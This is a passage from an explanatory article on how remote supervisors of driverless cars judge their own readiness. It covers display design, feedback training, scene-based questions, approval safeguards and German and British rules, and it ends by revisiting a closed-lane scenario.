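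Control rooms might also monitor their remote operators, and Shi and colleagues give fatigue monitoring as an example of such a safeguard. Han and colleagues used another part of their project to look for signs that predict how well a driver will take over. Thirty-two people played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car while sensors recorded their eyes, heart rate and skin conductance, which changes as people sweat. The best predictions came from data from the last 11 seconds before the takeover, and skin conductance was the most useful measure.

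A control room could use something like this to decide who needs a break. But it would measure only the supervisor's state, and a fully alert supervisor can still fail to see a lorry behind a van.

### A vivid display can raise confidence too

In an invented example, a supervisor with ordinary screens can take in 40% of the important information but believes they can take in 50%. With a headset, they can take in 50% but believe they can take in 80%. The headset raises their readiness by 10 percentage points, but it also increases their illusion of readiness from 10 points to 30.

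Supervisors with a more lifelike display may or may not be safer. If they look at the scene for as long as before, they will see more. If the lifelike view makes them confident enough to approve a manoeuvre after five seconds instead of 15, they could lose that benefit. To detect this, researchers testing a new display would have to ask people how sure they are and let them decide when they have seen enough.

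The display could also show supervisors what they can't see. Software could shade the areas that no camera covers and show the age of each picture, so that supervisors don't mistake a frozen image for an empty road. It could also draw a line across the oncoming lane where the view ends. If the van hides everything beyond 90 metres, a line at that distance would show the supervisor that they can't see the other 170 metres they need. This wouldn't improve the view, but it should make overconfidence less likely. The suggestion still needs testing.

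### Showing people what they missed

People who never learn what they have overlooked have little reason to doubt themselves. Airport security addresses this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. Screeners also see far more weapons this way than they would in ordinary work.

A control room could do the same with recorded traffic scenes. In a quiet spell, the supervisor would get a request that looks real but has no vehicle waiting for the answer. In some of these scenes, the proposed manoeuvre would be unsafe. This would give supervisors something to do and make it riskier for them to assume that every proposal is fine. The company would have to make sure real requests always come first.

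There is evidence from driver training that this kind of feedback changes where people look. Pradhan and colleagues developed a computer course in which new drivers mark the places in a traffic scene where a hazard might be hidden and then learn which ones they got wrong. In a 2009 test on real roads, trained drivers looked at the critical places 64% of the time and untrained drivers 37%. The result doesn't show whether trained drivers also became better at knowing what they had missed.

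To get better at judging their readiness, supervisors can practise stating how sure they are. In a 1980 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions, gave the probability that each answer was right, and received detailed feedback. Their probabilities became considerably more accurate, and nearly all the improvement came from the first round of feedback. The skill carried over modestly to several similar tasks and not at all to two others.

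One long training session might be enough, which would keep costs down. But people who have learned to judge their answers to quiz questions won't necessarily be better at judging a gap in traffic. Supervisors should probably practise with the screens and kinds of scenes they will have at work.

Trainers also need a way to score the answers that doesn't reward bluffing. A simple one is

penalty = (stated probability − result)²,

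where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take a supervisor who is right about 60% of the time. If they always say they are 90% sure, they get a penalty of 0.01 when they are right and 0.81 when they are wrong, which averages 0.33. If they say 60%, the average is 0.24. No other figure gives a lower average, so it pays to be honest.

Supervisors could get feedback on real decisions too. After an approval, the system could show them the next ten seconds from the vehicle's cameras and mark anything they couldn't see when they decided.

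### Questions that have to be answered from the scene

Trying to explain something can show you that you don't understand it. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips. People lowered their ratings after writing out, step by step, how a device worked. Traffic is a different subject, but a supervisor who has to describe the oncoming lane may also find that they understand it less well than they thought.

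The question "Is it safe to cross the line?" invites a general impression. These questions would be harder to answer without looking:

- Mark the farthest point of the oncoming lane that you can see.
- Is anyone on foot between the car and the end of the barrier?
- Where will the car go if something comes the other way?

The software can check the supervisor's answer to the first question. It can calculate from the length of the closed stretch and the car's planned speed that the supervisor needs about 260 metres of clear road. If they mark a point 90 metres away, the "approve" button stays disabled, so they don't have to notice for themselves that the view is too short.

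Each question should also ask about only one thing, unlike the prompt in the Austin school bus case.

After many similar requests, such as those for roadworks, a supervisor may click through the questions without thinking, and they will then add a few seconds to each request without any benefit. Occasional test scenes would help to reveal this. Longer handling times also make other vehicles wait, so a company should probably save the longer lists for manoeuvres that could lead to a serious crash.

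### Making the decision less demanding

It might seem simpler to ask supervisors how sure they are and block the manoeuvre if they are below, say, 95%. But 95% is nowhere near enough. Suppose that another minute of waiting costs everyone involved 10 euros in lost time, and a head-on crash costs a million. If waiting would remove the danger, the supervisor should approve the manoeuvre only if

probability of a crash × 1,000,000 < 10,

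which means a risk below one in 100,000. Nobody can feel the difference between being 99.9% and 99.999% sure. Approvals therefore need to depend on things that somebody can check, along with other safeguards in case the supervisor is wrong.

One such safeguard is the vehicle's own check, which German law requires. If the vehicle catches 99 out of 100 dangerous approvals, the supervisor can be wrong 100 times as often for the same overall risk, so one in 1,000 would be acceptable. (The figures are again invented.)

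Shi and colleagues describe a serious limit to this protection. When a remote assistant tells the vehicle that an area is drivable, the vehicle may ignore an object it had already detected there, which makes it less able to avoid a collision. They therefore want the assistant to keep watching after such an approval, as do Wolf and colleagues.

Keeping approvals narrow would help. Permission to cross a solid line shouldn't also make the vehicle ignore what its sensors detect in the oncoming lane. Shi and colleagues also mention limiting the vehicle's speed based on how close other objects are, which would leave more time to stop.

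Supervisors also need an easy way to refuse. If a menu offers only "approve" and "reject", a person who can't see enough has to choose between two claims about the road. An "I cannot tell" button lets them report that they don't know. German law supports refusing when the data are too poor. In Wolf and colleagues' framework, a vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition if nobody can specify a workable alternative. As a last resort, a field operator can travel to the vehicle and drive it away.

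The "I cannot tell" button will only help if supervisors feel free to use it. If a company praises them for short handling times and questions every use of the button, they will soon learn to guess instead.

Some approvals may warrant a second supervisor. How much this helps depends on why supervisors make mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous proposals, and in 40 of them the cameras don't show the danger. In the other 960, each supervisor overlooks the danger 5% of the time.

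| Invented case | Danger not on camera | Danger overlooked | Dangerous approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 40 | 48 | 88 |
| Two supervisors who decide separately | 40 | About 2 | About 42 |

The second supervisor prevents nearly all the oversights but none of the mistakes caused by the cameras. The benefit would be smaller if the second person knew the first one's answer or was distracted by the same thing on the screen. A worker at the barrier, who has a different view, might be more useful than a second expert in the control room. Dix and colleagues suggest a variation in which specially trained staff handle high-risk manoeuvres, as in aviation.

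A good stopping place can make the supervisor's decision easier. A car that recognises the closure sign from 300 metres away could call the supervisor about 22 seconds earlier and stop where its cameras can see past the queue. Temporary traffic lights would help both supervisors and human drivers, but somebody has to pay for them and the car has to recognise them reliably.

### What Dix and colleagues and the DVR asked for

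Dix and colleagues end their article with seven recommendations. They cover more than readiness, and some are partly lists of open questions:

| Recommendation | Main effect on readiness |
|---|---|
| Give supervisors information that allows a full and reliable judgement | Raises actual readiness |
| Analyse the job before setting qualifications and training | Raises actual readiness, and could correct felt readiness |
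| Design a healthy workplace with varied and meaningful tasks | Protects actual readiness during a shift |
| Define clearly where driverless vehicles may operate and what those roads need | Reduces the readiness needed |
| Let vehicles show other road users that they are deactivated, in contact with a supervisor or under remote control | Reduces pressure to decide quickly |
| Protect data and secure the software, including its updates | Keeps the supervisor's information trustworthy |
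| Have independent organisations inspect hardware, software and every update | Reduces the readiness needed |

The most specific recommendation, on information, is to highlight important clues on the screen, limit each supervisor to an area of perhaps 30 km around the workplace, and test their knowledge of that area. A supervisor who knows that the road bends just after the petrol station will be less surprised by a car coming round the bend. But local knowledge doesn't help with roadworks that appeared that morning, and it could make the supervisor overconfident about a street that has changed.

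Dix and colleagues cite workplace research in which well-designed tasks predicted 25% of people's self-rated performance and 45% of their engagement. This is a good reason to design better jobs, but it doesn't show that supervisors with well-designed tasks would make fewer mistakes, because overconfident people overrate their own performance.

Frequent software updates are a problem for supervisors' judgment of their own readiness as well as for security. Dix and colleagues report that Tesla installed new software about every two or three days in 2020. Updates can change what a vehicle detects, so what a supervisor has learned about it may be wrong a month later.

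The DVR's 2022 paper is about people in the vehicle, although much of it would apply in a control room. The DVR calls on the transport ministry to take full account of traffic psychology when it makes rules, and on the authorities to set up an independent commission of psychologists. The commission would advise on how driver and vehicle interact, how people learn to use automation, and who is fit to use it. The DVR also wants common criteria for the design of safety-relevant functions, even if that leaves manufacturers fewer ways to make their cars distinctive. It does not specify what the requirements should be.

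### What the rules require

The German rules for technical supervisors focus on formal qualifications. Besides a driving licence, the draft that Dix and colleagues discussed required a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's diploma. They considered this premature because nobody had yet analysed what the job involves. They also pointed out that professional passenger drivers must meet special standards of health, mental performance and reliability.

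The digital industry association Bitkom objected for a different reason. In its *Stellungnahme Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022), it argued that large fleets need a division of labour and that staff who assist the supervisor shouldn't need a technical or academic qualification. It expected the requirement to make hiring harder without improving safety. Bitkom's members have an interest in cheaper staff, but the psychologists' argument supports the same conclusion, since an engineer may understand why a sensor has failed and still overestimate how much of the road the cameras show.

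The final regulation, Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), dates from June 2022, and lawmakers last amended it in May 2026. Shi and colleagues summarize its section on supervisors but mention no comparison of supervisors' confidence with their accuracy.

Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025) covers remote drivers, and a draft of it made the vehicle's keeper responsible for training. According to DVR's comment on that draft, *Entwurf einer Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften zur Erprobung von Kraftfahrzeugen* (2024), a remote driver would count as competent after a course covering at least eleven subjects. A course can explain a camera's limits, but attending it doesn't prove that a driver will recognise them in traffic.

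The insurers' association GDV criticised the proposed equipment rules for setting only a few, very general requirements for the control station's displays and ergonomics. The more specific rules mostly carried over what a driver in the vehicle needs, such as a sufficient view. GDV noted that lawmakers could have used aviation's decades of experience with remote control.

Great Britain puts more of the responsibility on companies. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a licensed operator has to detect and deal with problems during a journey without a responsible person on board, though the Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations. Britain also has a guide to human factors in remote operation, BSI Flex 1887, but Shi and colleagues note that it addresses trials and early deployment. A licensing system could require operators to test how often their supervisors approve unsafe manoeuvres,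 and how sure the supervisors are when they do. No rule in either country appears to require such a test yet.

The closest thing is the German condition that the data must allow the supervisor to judge the manoeuvre. Supervisors decide for themselves whether the data meet this condition.

### The closed lane again

With the more promising measures in place, the car driving to the airport might recognise the closure sign early, call the control room and stop a little way back from the barrier. The supervisor would watch a short replay and then turn to the live pictures, where the software would have highlighted the oncoming cars it can detect and shaded the area behind the van.

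When prompted to show how far they can see, the supervisor marks a point 90 metres away. That isn't far enough, so the approval stays locked. The supervisor presses "I cannot tell", tells the family about the delay, and speaks to a worker through the car's loudspeaker. The worker stops the oncoming traffic. The supervisor confirms on the live view that the traffic has stopped, allows the car to cross the line at walking pace with its own sensors still active, and watches until it is back in its lane.

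This might take two or three minutes, which will annoy the drivers behind. If there is no worker and the van doesn't move, the supervisor can suggest a different route or send a field operator, but the family may miss their flight.
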